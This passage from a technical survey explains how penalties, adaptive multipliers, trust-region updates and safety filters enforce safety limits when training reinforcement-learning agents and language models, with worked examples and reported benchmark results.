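An enormous weight makes training slower and less stable in practice, though in theory it lets an engineer manage without knowing the threshold. With a quadratic penalty, the total curves much more sharply outside the limit than inside it, a problem called ill-conditioning. To get within 0.001 of the limit in the convex example, ρ must be 999, and gradient descent is then unstable unless the step size is below 0.001. At that step size it takes about 350 steps to get from x = 0 to the limit, compared with 4 at a step size of 0.1.

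A linear penalty has no such curvature, but its kink at the limit can send the search far back inside it. With ρ = 100 and a step size of 0.01, the slope just over the limit is about 98, so the next step lands near x = 0.02. The search then needs more than thirty steps to return to the limit, and if training stops before then, the result is more cautious than necessary. With ρ = 3, a step from the same point moves x back by only 0.01.

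Noise makes this worse because training estimates the constraint's gradient from a limited number of rollouts, and the penalty multiplies the error by ρ and its variance by ρ². *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes over-conservative policies and persistent violations as the two results of a poorly tuned penalty weight. Noise contributes to the excess caution because the penalty switches on whenever a batch shows a violation. A policy exactly at the limit appears to break it in about half of all batches, so the penalty often acts on feasible policies. If the multiplier is 2 and the weight is 20, the reward's push toward violation and the penalty's push back balance when about one batch in ten shows a violation. With normally distributed noise, the policy then settles about 1.3 standard errors inside the limit.

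Large penalties can also discourage exploration. A drone that loses thousands of points in its first crashes may learn to stay on the ground before it discovers that flying earns reward. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest sufficient penalty, although their theorem also holds for any larger one.

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, tested how an oversized penalty weight affects training. They used a quadratic penalty to enforce a limit on agents that had to visit as many different situations as evenly as possible. In a small grid world, raising the weight from 1 to 100 doubled training from 5,000 to 10,000 epochs but barely changed the final result. During the last thousand epochs, the policy trained with the penalty was within 0.01 of meeting the limit at 92% of checkpoints, compared with 51%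 for a method with an adaptive multiplier. On a task of swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, the figures late in training were 94% and 53%.

Wolf and colleagues also prove that the final policy comes within any chosen ε of the best achievable value and, on average, exceeds the limit by at most ε. Many earlier guarantees covered only an average over all the policies produced during training, which nobody can deploy. The proof handles non-convexity by describing a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action, because the problem is convex in those frequencies. It requires a finite number of states and actions, no duality gap, and a well-behaved correspondence between frequencies and weights, which the paper verifies for policies stored as tables. The weight must grow like 1/ε, as in the convex example, and the number of rollouts like 1/ε⁶, so halving ε takes about 64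 times as many rollouts. The result is valuable in theory, but it calls for too many rollouts to be practical for training.

### A fixed penalty for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. A variant called Safe RLHF adds a cost model that scores harmfulness, and adjusts the weight on cost during training. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, consider this adjustment unstable and burdensome to tune. Their method, CS-RLHF, uses a new cost model and a fixed linear violation penalty. It maximises

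J(θ) − ρ·max(0, C(θ) − d),

where J is the average reward over prompts and answers, C is the average cost, and d is the permitted average cost.

Their theorem limits how far the best policy under this objective can exceed d. Let v be its violation, let J₁ be its average reward, and let J₀ be the average reward of the constrained solution, which pays no penalty. The best penalised policy must score at least as well as the constrained solution, so J₁ − ρv ≥ J₀, and therefore

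v ≤ (J₁ − J₀)/ρ.

If every reward lies between 0 and R, the difference J₁ − J₀ is at most R, and a weight of R/ε keeps the violation within ε. The published theorem uses this weight but allows rewards from −R to R, so the difference can reach 2R and the weight must be 2R/ε. The proof omits the factor of two because it assumes that the constrained solution's average reward is not negative.

For example, let R = 1, ε = 0.1 and d = 0, and suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a safe one with reward −1 and cost 0 and a harmful one with reward 1 and cost 0.15. At the published weight of 10, the harmful answer scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is higher than the safe answer's −1, and it violates the limit by 0.15. At a weight of 20, the harmful answer scores 1 − 3 = −2, which is lower than the safe answer's score.

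In practice, the correction is small compared with the bound itself. Pandit and colleagues trained with a weight of 20, which would cap the violation at 0.1 if rewards ran from −1 to 1. But their settings clip scores only at 50, and rewards that used this whole range would give a cap of 5, while the cost model's scores never exceed 1. They say they chose a moderate weight by experiment, without using R.

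The theorem also concerns the global optimum, which gradient training may not find. It is about the average cost, so it doesn't rule out individual harmful answers. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety only in expectation. During training, they compare each batch's average cost with the limit, so a harmful answer incurs no penalty if the other answers keep the average within the limit.

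Applying the penalty again after training brings the method closer to enforcing a limit on individual answers. The model generates ten answers to a prompt, and the system picks the one with the highest reward minus its own penalty. If at least one of the ten is within the limit, the same inequality, with the same correction, bounds how far the chosen answer can exceed it. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the chosen answers safe, compared with 49 when the model was trained with Safe RLHF. The bound applies to the cost model's score, so it doesn't protect against answers that the cost model scores incorrectly.

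The experiments with different weights show the expected trade-off between safety and helpfulness. With weights between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into harmful output, remained unsafe. With a weight of 30, every answer fell in the safe region, but many became much less helpful. That loss is a little surprising, because an exact penalty on the average cost should have no effect once the average meets the limit. Noisy batches or oversized updates could explain it. The limit d could also explain it, because the settings list it as −0.4 and −0.5, although costs lie between 0 and 1. If those values are on the same scale as the costs, every batch breaks the limit and the penalty never switches off, which makes the objective an ordinary weighted sum. The figures may instead refer to the cost model's raw score, where −0.4 corresponds to a probability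 of harm of about 0.40.

Human judges compared answers to 1,172 prompts. Counting a tie as half a win, they preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. They preferred it to SACPO, which aligns a model in successive stages, 60% of the time for helpfulness and 52% for harmlessness, and to a variant, P-SACPO, 57% and 51% of the time. The abstract reports approximately 60% for both qualities, which is higher than most of these results.

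Because CS-RLHF changes both the cost model and the penalty, Pandit and colleagues also tested each change separately on JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 jailbreak prompts:

| Cost model | Weight on cost | Answers judged safe | Answers judged safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed violation penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Adaptive | 71.0% | 64.5% |
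| CS-RLHF | Fixed violation penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty raised the share of safe answers by 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and 20.5 with the new one, without reducing helpfulness. This is the best evidence in the paper for the penalty itself. But the gain may have come either from penalising only violations or from a heavier weight on cost, since an adaptive multiplier may well have stayed below 20. Training with an ordinary weighted sum at the same weight would help separate the two.

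## Weights that adapt during training

Training can also adjust the weight on a constraint. In primal-dual training, the weight is a multiplier λ that rises while the policy violates the limit and falls while there is slack.

### Two updates

The method starts from the Lagrangian, L(θ) + λ·g(θ), which is the weighted sum with λ as a second variable. Training looks for

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of L(θ) + λ·g(θ).

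This is equivalent to the constrained problem. For a fixed policy, the maximum of the total over λ depends on the sign of g(θ). If g(θ) is positive, the total grows without bound as λ grows. If g(θ) is negative, the total is largest at λ = 0, where it equals L(θ). If g(θ) is zero, the total equals L(θ) for every λ. The maximum is therefore infinite for an infeasible policy and equal to the task loss for a feasible one, so the policy with the lowest maximum is the constrained solution.

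In practice λ can't jump to infinity, and training moves both variables in small steps. In the version that Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, describe as dominant in constrained deep learning, each round consists of a dual update and then a primal update:

dual: λ ← max(0, λ + η_d·g(θ))

primal: θ ← θ − η_p·(∇L(θ) + λ·∇g(θ)),

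where η_d and η_p are step sizes. With η_d = 0 the multiplier never moves, which gives back the fixed weighted sum.

In the earlier convex example, we minimise (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. The solution is x = 1 and the optimal multiplier is 2. We start at x = 2 and λ = 0, with η_d = 0.5 and η_p = 0.1. The violation is 1, so the dual update raises λ to 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. At x = 2 the loss has slope 0 and the constraint has slope 1, so the primal update moves x to 2 − 0.1 × (0 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.95.

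The dual update uses only the value of g, which a crash simulator, a test suite or a reviewer can supply, while the primal update uses the gradient of g. If a limit can be checked but not differentiated, an engineer can still adjust λ correctly but has no gradient to multiply by it.

### Overshoot and violation

Continuing the same run gives these values:

| Round | λ | x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
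| 1 | 0.50 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 2.09 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 2.71 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| 25 | 1.87 | 1.01 |

The multiplier λ passes its correct value of 2 by round 5, but x is still far over the limit, so λ keeps rising. By the time x gets back under the limit in round 10, λ is large enough to push x down to 0.81. The slack then lowers λ, and x drifts over the limit again in round 25. These swings shrink, and the values eventually settle at x = 1 and λ = 2. Belouadah and colleagues describe the same lag in policy training, where policies are unsafe while the multiplier is small and overcautious once it has grown too large.

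Some violation is unavoidable if the multiplier λ starts at zero. Each dual update adds η_d·g(θ), so as long as λ never falls back to zero, its final value is η_d times the sum of g(θ) over all updates, with violations counted as positive and slack as negative. In the example that sum has to be 2/0.5 = 4, however the policy is updated. A larger η_d reduces the total but makes the overshoot worse. Starting λ near its final value also helps, if there is a good estimate of it. Otherwise this kind of training should be done in a simulator or another setting where violations do no damage.

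### Adding curvature

On the cosine problem (minimise cos x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5) the swings grow instead of shrinking. The solution is x = π/6 with a multiplier of 0.577. At that point the second derivative of the Lagrangian is

−cos x − λ·sin x = −0.866 − 0.289 = −1.155,

so the solution is a local maximum of the Lagrangian in x. A primal update goes downhill, which means away from the solution on either side. The multiplier does respond, but only after x has moved, and the response is too late to damp the motion. A run that reaches π/2 stays there, because the slope of sin x is zero at that point and no multiplier can change that.

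The solution itself is valid, because it only has to be better than nearby points that meet the limit. Gradient descent on the Lagrangian also compares it with points that violate the limit.

The augmented Lagrangian repairs this by adding a quadratic penalty while keeping the multiplier. Its general form is

L(θ) + (1/2ρ)·[max(0, λ + ρ·g(θ))² − λ²],

and wherever λ + ρ·g(θ) is positive, it expands to L(θ) + λ·g(θ) + (ρ/2)·g(θ)². At the cosine solution g is zero, so the new term changes neither the value nor the slope. It does add curvature, equal to ρ times the square of the constraint's slope. That slope is cos(π/6) = 0.866 and its square is 0.75, so the total curvature is −1.155 + 0.75ρ. It is positive when ρ exceeds about 1.54, and the solution then lies at the bottom of a small bowl. For a limit of ε in place of 0.5, the threshold is (1 − ε²)^(−3/2), which is about 12 when ε = 0.9. Under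 regularity conditions, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien note, every strict local solution of a constrained problem has a finite threshold of this kind.

A quadratic penalty alone needs an ever larger weight to bring the solution closer to the limit. The augmented Lagrangian can keep its weight fixed because the multiplier also moves the solution toward the limit. In the convex example with ρ = 2, minimising the total with λ = 0 gives x = 1.5, the same result as the penalty alone. Raising λ by ρ times the violation and minimising again gives x = 1.25. Repeating this gives x = 1.125, and each further round halves the remaining violation.

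The gradient of the augmented Lagrangian multiplies ∇g by max(0, λ + ρ·g(θ)), which combines accumulated past violations with the current one. In the run in the table, adding ρ = 4 stops the oscillation, but x approaches the limit from above and is still at 1.09 after ten rounds. The violations during training still add up to 4.

Many practitioners get the same damping by adding a term to the multiplier's update that is proportional to the change in the violation since the last round, a technique from control engineering known as PI control. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that for equality constraints this produces exactly the same sequence of policies as gradient steps on the augmented Lagrangian, and that for inequality constraints the two methods converge to the same set of solutions. This explains why PI control works, and engineers can use it to set the damping coefficient as they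 would set ρ, high enough to supply the curvature but not so high that training becomes ill-conditioned. The result holds when the policy takes a single gradient step per multiplier update. With several steps, or a second-order optimiser, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian.

CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, changes the damping according to how steep the constraint is. If g were a straight slope, the shortest step back to the limit would have length g(θ)/‖∇g(θ)‖. For a violation of 0.1, this is 0.05 where the gradient has length 2 and 0.5 where it has length 0.2. CSPO therefore multiplies ∇g by

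λ + α·max(0, g(θ))/‖∇g(θ)‖²,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation to remove. Corrections are strong where the constraint is flat and gentle where it is steep, and they vanish once the policy is feasible.

Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine simulated navigation and locomotion tasks with a cost limit of 25. The closest comparison is APPO, which combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty that ignores steepness. On a four-legged robot, CSPO earned a reward of 3,232 to APPO's 2,961, and both stayed within the limit. On one navigation task, CSPO earned 23.8 to APPO's 23.1, with overlapping confidence intervals. On the simulated cheetah, CSPO earned only 2,008 at a cost of 15.5, while FOCOPS, a competing method, earned 2,871 at a cost of 20.3. Scaling by steepness seems to help in some tasks, but it depends on a good estimate of ∇g. Belouadah and colleagues say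 the scaling becomes less effective when costs are sparse or discontinuous, as they are when the safety check only passes or fails.

### Policies that keep switching

Damping doesn't help with the monitoring task of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, in which an agent divides its time between a base and two regions. No fixed combination of the rewards makes the right policy the only optimal one, and adapting the multipliers only changes the combination. The agent keeps returning to the base until the shortfall in time spent in the regions raises one region's multiplier above both 1 and the other region's multiplier. It then stays in that region until the multiplier falls again. Training therefore cycles through three wrong policies, and stopping at any round yields one of them.

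Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such problems are common. An unconstrained decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one often requires a random policy. In those cases, the random policy and a deterministic one must have the same weighted reward at the optimal multipliers, so maximising that reward doesn't determine which of them is chosen.

Averaged over the whole run, however, the behaviour is correct. Their remedy is to adjust the multipliers while the policy is in use, and to make them part of the state it observes. During training, the algorithm draws multiplier values at random and teaches one network the best behaviour for each, without enforcing any limit. In use, the multipliers start at zero, and every few steps the system raises the one for any region that has received too little time. Each multiplier therefore tracks its region's shortfall,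 and the network switches behaviour when a multiplier gets large enough.

If some policy meets every limit with room to spare, and some technical conditions hold, this scheme meets every limit in the long run with probability one. Its reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the multiplier's step size. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements.

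Ordinary primal-dual training gives a similar guarantee on average if training continues while the policy is in use, but the network must relearn its behaviour at each switch. In the simulation by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, one multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, and the policy switched roughly 8,000 rollouts later. Averaging all the policies from training would also work in principle, but it normally requires storing every version of the network.

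State augmentation suits a patrol robot because the robot can later make up time it missed in a region. It suits collisions poorly because the multiplier rises only after the limit has been broken, and careful driving afterwards can't undo a crash.

### Language models

In 2023, Dai and colleagues brought the Lagrangian method to language models with Safe RLHF. With J(θ), C(θ) and d again standing for the average reward, the average cost and the permitted average cost, its objective is

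max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(θ) − λ·(C(θ) − d).

Suppose one answer has reward 0.8 and cost 0.3, and a more careful one has reward 0.5 and cost 0.1. Each answer's score is its reward minus λ times its cost. At λ = 1 training favors the first answer, which scores 0.5 to the other's 0.4, but at λ = 2 it favors the careful one, which scores 0.3 to the other's 0.2. The multiplier λ keeps rising until the average cost meets the limit.

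Many developers have since moved to GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) found in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that dividing by the standard deviation interferes with multipliers if the engineer adds up the rewards and costs first.

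Dividing the combined scores by their standard deviation can cancel the weighting set by the multipliers, which are shares that add up to one. Suppose the constraint's share has risen to 0.95, leaving 0.05 for the reward, and none of the sampled answers to a prompt breaks the limit. The combined scores then differ only by 0.05 times the difference in reward. Their standard deviation also contains the factor 0.05, so the division cancels it, and training optimizes the reward on this prompt at full strength. More generally, the same standard deviation divides the reward and every constraint term, so raising one multiplier also changes how strongly the reward and all the other constraints act.

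Constrained GRPO fixes this by standardising the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers. In the example, the reward now counts for 0.05, as intended. But a violation now counts for more the rarer it is in its group. A single violation among 16 answers gets a standardised cost of 3.9, while eight violations get 1 each. Training therefore no longer follows the gradient of the original Lagrangian, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge. The limit is unaffected because the dual update still uses the plain violation rate.

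They tested the method on a driving benchmark with a model that plans a car's path from images. Three limits required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and keep to the correct direction in 99% of scenes. The overall score combines safety with progress and comfort, and is zero for any scene where the car breaks a safety rule.

| Training method | No at-fault collision | Stays in drivable area | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes |
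|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the overall score | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Constrained GRPO, summed first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardised first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

The two safety columns are for real scenes. Standardising first clearly helps GRPO, especially in the synthetic scenes, which test whether the car can recover from a bad position. PPO with an ordinary multiplier is about as good overall, so standardising mostly removes a problem that GRPO created. Training directly on the overall score made the model worse. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the loss of signal when any violation sets the score to zero. No method met the 99% target for either rule in the table, and even with the best one, the car left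 the drivable area in about 7% of scenes.

Girgis and colleagues made short answers the objective and correctness a constraint on school mathematics problems. A model with seven billion parameters solved 88.7% of the problems correctly when the scores were standardised separately and 73.1% when they were summed first. PPO with a multiplier reached 89.1%.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies Constrained GRPO to a robot arm that works among obstacles. The policy trains inside a video model that predicts what the camera would see, so training causes no real collisions. A small network estimates the probability of contact at each step, and the multiplier rises when the average of the 16 highest estimates in a run exceeds 0.2. On a simulated benchmark with obstacles near the target, the share of tasks completed without collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. A collision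 that the network fails to predict doesn't raise the multiplier.

### Missed referrals

The results are much weaker in medicine. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, built a simulated general practice from 2,428 real cases that two senior physicians had checked. A language model questions the patient, orders examinations and tests, and then either treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. The safety cost covers both missed referrals and unnecessary ones. They trained Qwen2.5, a seven-billion-parameter model, with ordinary GRPO and with Constrained GRPO:

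| Training | Correct diagnoses | Required referrals missed | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| GRPO | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% |
| Constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% |

The constrained method still missed 82.1% of the required referrals, or about 165 of the 201 patients in the test set who needed one. Ordinary GRPO missed 168. A difference of three patients is well within sampling error, so the table is evidence that the constraint made almost no difference to missed referrals.

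Chen and colleagues capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable, and say that the method has no formal safety guarantee. A multiplier that reaches the cap can't increase in response to further violations, so it acts as a fixed weight. A single multiplier for both kinds of error may also be too crude, since a model can reduce missed referrals by referring more people. Raising the multiplier increases the penalty for errors, but doesn't help the model recognise which patients need a specialist.

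The model is also small. Without any training on the benchmark, GPT-5.4 missed 51.2% of the required referrals and Claude Opus 4.7 missed 67.2%, even though Claude had the highest diagnostic accuracy, at 70.0%. Better medical knowledge evidently doesn't solve the problem by itself. None of these rates would be acceptable in a clinic, and every model in the study would have failed a release check on missed referrals.

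### Limiting how many answers get worse

Safe RLHF limits only the average cost. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, instead limit how often safety gets worse when a developer fine-tunes a model on new data. They start with a reference model and a set of prompts paired with safe answers. For each pair, the degradation Δ is the increase in the model's loss on the safe answer since fine-tuning began. The limit requires that

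share of examples with Δ > τ ≤ α.

They set τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, so at most 5% of the safe answers may become more than about 10% less likely. This is a chance constraint, which limits the probability of an event. Here the event is such a drop in the likelihood of a prepared safe answer, which is only indirect evidence of harm in what the model writes.

Counting the examples over a threshold gives no useful gradient, because the count stays constant until an example crosses the threshold and then jumps. Entesari and Fazlyab replace each example's count of 0 or 1 with a ramp, max(0, 1 + β·(Δ − τ)), which is never below the count. If the average of the ramp is at most α, the share of examples over the threshold is also at most α.

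With their main setting of β = 10, the ramp simplifies to max(0, 10Δ), and the constraint becomes

average of max(0, Δ) ≤ 0.005.

Despite the paper's title, the experiments therefore do limit an average. This average is stricter than usual because answers that became safer can't offset those that became less safe. The limit on it is low enough to guarantee the 5% limit on the examples it covers, but it is also very conservative: if 4% of the examples degraded by 0.2 and the rest didn't change, the chance constraint would hold, but the average would be 0.008 and training would act to lower it.

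Their main method calculates a new weight on ∇g at every step instead of using a slowly changing multiplier. The weight is zero if the ordinary fine-tuning step respects the limit, and otherwise just large enough to correct the step. In theory, a model that starts out feasible stays feasible throughout training, but the calculation uses batches of ten examples, and Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that sampling noise can lead to violations.

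To test it, they trained three models on 5,000 safe answers and then fine-tuned each on 1,000 examples of a task, half of which they had replaced with harmful conversations. A classifier then judged the models' answers to 700 harmful prompts. These are the results for Qwen-3.5-4B, averaged over three runs except in the first row:

| Fine-tuning | Harmful answers, sentiment task | Accuracy, sentiment task | Harmful answers, mathematics task | Accuracy, mathematics task |
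|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| With the safety limit | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

On the sentiment task, the method prevented the rise in harmful answers with little loss in performance. On mathematics, it lost most of the gain in accuracy. Another method, SafeGrad, reached 54.2% accuracy on mathematics, but 49.5% of its answers to the harmful prompts were harmful.

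The limit is relative, so it can only preserve whatever safety the reference model has. The reference model for Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 78.6% of the prompts, and fine-tuning with the limit kept this between 77.6% and 79.4%, so the method worked as designed but left the model very unsafe. The limit can also fail to preserve a safer starting point. When Entesari and Fazlyab began with a version of Qwen-3.5-4B that gave harmful answers to only 20.4% of the prompts, fine-tuning on the sentiment task raised this to 37.8% despite the limit. They suggest that loss on prepared answers doesn't capture some of what made that version safer, and that the threshold, which they hadn't retuned, may have been too loose.

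They also solved the same constrained problem with an ordinary adaptive multiplier. On mathematics, 38.0% of the model's answers were harmful, compared with 30.3% for the step-by-step correction in the same experiment. Accuracy was about 15% with either method. The corresponding harmful-answer rates were 34.6% and 32.4% on a news task, and 31.1% and 31.7% on the sentiment task. These last two differences are small enough to be noise. The step-by-step correction takes about twice as long per step as ordinary fine-tuning because it needs a separate backward pass for ∇g, and the multiplier avoids most of that extra time.

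## Keeping every update or action within the limit

Penalties and multipliers let a policy break the limit during training and rely on later updates to correct the violation. An engineer who wants the limit to hold throughout can require every training update to produce a policy with g(θ) ≤ 0. This requires the value of g and its gradient with respect to the weights. Alternatively, the system can replace any unsafe command before carrying it out, which usually requires a model of how the system responds to commands.

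### Limiting each update

The textbook method is projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves to the nearest feasible point. In the earlier convex example, which minimises (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, a run from x = 0 with a step size of 0.1 goes to 0.4, 0.72 and 0.976. The next step would reach 1.18, so projection moves x back to 1, where it stays. Projection is easy here because the limit is itself a bound on x. For a neural network, nobody can write down which weights give an acceptable expected cost, so there is no formula for the nearest feasible weights.

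Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, therefore replaced the limit with a straight-line approximation around the current weights. If Δ is the change in the weights, each update of their method, CPO, solves

minimise ∇L(θ)·Δ subject to g(θ) + ∇g(θ)·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

The first expression is the predicted change in the task loss, and the first constraint limits the predicted value of g after the update. The second constraint keeps the update within a trust region, where these predictions should be reasonably accurate. The matrix H measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the policy's action probabilities, so δ limits the change in behaviour. Solving this problem also produces a multiplier, which CPO computes anew at every update instead of adjusting the old one slowly.

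CPO estimates ∇g from rollouts with a policy-gradient estimator, which uses the sampled costs and the probabilities of the sampled actions. The cost can therefore be a black box, as long as the rollouts include its values.

If the policy is far over the limit, there may be no step in the trust region that satisfies the approximate constraint. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the task and reduces the predicted cost as much as possible. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) avoids this case by first taking the best step for the task within the trust region and then projecting the result onto the approximate constraint.

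A problem with two weights shows the difference. Suppose that steps have length at most 1, that task performance improves by 1 per unit of the first weight, and that g rises by 0.6 per unit of the first weight and 0.8 per unit of the second.

| Starting point | Method | Predicted task gain | Predicted change in g | Step length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 inside the limit | CPO | 0.90 | +0.2 | 1 |
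| 0.2 inside the limit | PCPO | 0.76 | +0.2 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 over the limit | CPO (recovery) | −0.60 | −1.0 | 1 |
| 1.5 over the limit | PCPO | −0.26 | −1.5 | 1.70 |

When the policy is within the limit, CPO improves task performance more than PCPO because it picks the best permitted step. When the policy is over the limit, PCPO gives up less task performance and is predicted to remove the whole violation, but its step is 1.7 times the permitted length, so the prediction is less reliable. For this reason, the bound that Yang and colleagues prove on the violation after an update grows with the violation before it.

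In the experiments of Achiam and colleagues, CPO kept simulated robots close to the cost limit for most of training. Primal-dual training kept a four-legged robot roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at about iteration 350, when the cost spiked. With a fixed penalty weight of 1, the same robot incurred enormous costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. Yang and colleagues report that PCPO accumulated 66 times less violation than CPO at the same reward on one simple task and 15 times less on another.

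Both papers prove that an update from a feasible policy leaves an expected cost of at most

d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²,

where d and γ are again the budget and the discount factor, and ε is the largest expected change in future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. For the δ of 0.0001 that Yang and colleagues use and a discount factor of 0.99, the second term is 140ε. Even if ε is only 0.1, the bound allows the cost to exceed the budget by 14. This is far too loose to certify a policy, and it also assumes exact averages, which rollouts can only estimate. Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin by training against a stricter cost, which included the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

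Part of the problem is that a straight-line approximation is inaccurate when the limit is curved. Suppose the limit is g(x) ≤ 0, with g(x) = x² − 1, and start from x = 0.5, where g is −0.75 and its slope is 1. The straight-line approximation permits a step of 0.75, which ends at x = 1.25 and breaks the limit. Adding Δ² to the predicted value of g changes the condition to −0.75 + Δ + Δ² ≤ 0, which permits a step of 0.5 and ends exactly at the limit. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) uses a correction of this kind to keep a controller stable after every update. This is possible because its stability conditions are explicit formulas with exact gradients. A limit on expected cost has no such formula, and its estimated gradient is noisy.

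### When the permitted cost is zero

A positive cost budget makes little sense if every cost is a collision. With a budget of zero, almost any untrained policy starts over the limit, and CPO spends much of its time in recovery. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, use an example to show how this can permanently limit a policy's reward. Action a in the first state leads to a second state, where repeating a risks a cost but action b is safe and earns the reward. The best policy takes a and then b. CPO's updates never make a more likely in the first state, because that would raise the chance of reaching the state where a mistake is possible. A policy that starts by choosing a half the time therefore never earns more than half of the available reward.

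SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, which leaves part of the step for improving task performance. Setting β = 1 gives CPO's rule. In practice, the algorithm computes the best step for the task and the best step for safety, then blends them so that the result just meets the requirement. In the second case in the table above, the largest possible reduction in g is 1, so β = 0.75 requires a reduction of 0.75. The blend is 16% task step and 84% safety step, and it lowers task performance by 0.35, compared with 0.60 for CPO's recovery step.

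Task performance still gets worse in this example. Wagner and colleagues guarantee that a small enough update improves safety, and that it doesn't reduce task performance if the pure safety step wouldn't. They also prove that an idealised version of the algorithm converges to the best zero-cost policy when the numbers of states and actions are finite. Like CPO, the algorithm needs the slope of the expected cost, which it estimates from rollouts.

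They compared it with ten earlier methods on simulated robot tasks, using two measures. The safety probability is the share of episodes without any violation. The safe reward is the average reward over all episodes, with every violating episode counted as zero. These are the results for a car driving in a circle and for a simple robot that must reach a goal among hazards:

| Method | Circle: safe reward | Circle: safety probability | Goal: safe reward | Goal: safety probability |
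|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 99% | 1.6 | 68% |
| CPO | 0.96 | 99% | −1.3 | 86% |
| PCPO | 11 | 89% | −1.3 | 81% |
| P3O | 7.1 | 94% | −0.02 | 64% |
| FOCOPS | 8.1 | 96% | 2.2 | 34% |
| PPO with a multiplier | 7.5 | 86% | 1.3 | 47% |

SB-TRPO offers the best compromise here, though it does not have the best value in every column. CPO is at least as safe on both tasks but accomplishes very little. Its updates were mostly perpendicular to the direction that improves reward, or pointed away from it. On the circle task, SB-TRPO's updates were mostly within 60 to 70 degrees of that direction. The safe reward overstates the performance of methods that do badly, because it counts a violating episode as zero, which raises an average that would otherwise be negative.

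The comparison also puts multipliers at a disadvantage. Cost can't be negative, so with a budget of zero there is never any slack and a multiplier can only rise. But giving the earlier methods a budget of 15 didn't solve the problem. On the easier tasks they became much less safe without earning much more reward, and on the harder ones they earned modestly more reward but were clearly less safe.

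Neither SB-TRPO nor CPO reliably met a zero-cost requirement on the goal task. As the last column of the table shows, SB-TRPO broke the limit in 32% of episodes, and even CPO did so in 14%. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to noisy gradients and to costs that occur too rarely to give a clear signal. They recommend pairing their method with a safeguard in deployment.

### Correcting each action

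Such a safeguard first needs a definition of a safe action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) counts an action as safe only if it leaves the system in a recoverable state, from which some policy can still respect the limits for good. Given the policy's proposed action a₀ in state s, the safeguard solves

minimise ‖a − a₀‖² subject to B(s, a) ≤ 0,

where B(s, a) ≤ 0 marks the safe actions. Engineers call this smallest correction a projection layer when it is the last layer of the network, and a safety filter when it is a separate module.

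The safe actions are often those that satisfy a barrier condition. Suppose a drone must stay at least two metres from a wall, and let h be its distance from the wall minus two metres. Under this condition, h can shrink by at most αh per second, where α is a constant. With α = 0.5, a drone three metres from the wall has h = 1 and may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second. If the policy commands 2 metres per second toward the wall and 1 along it, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.5 and leaves the speed along the wall unchanged. The permitted approach speed falls to zero as the drone nears the two-metre line, so the drone never crosses it.

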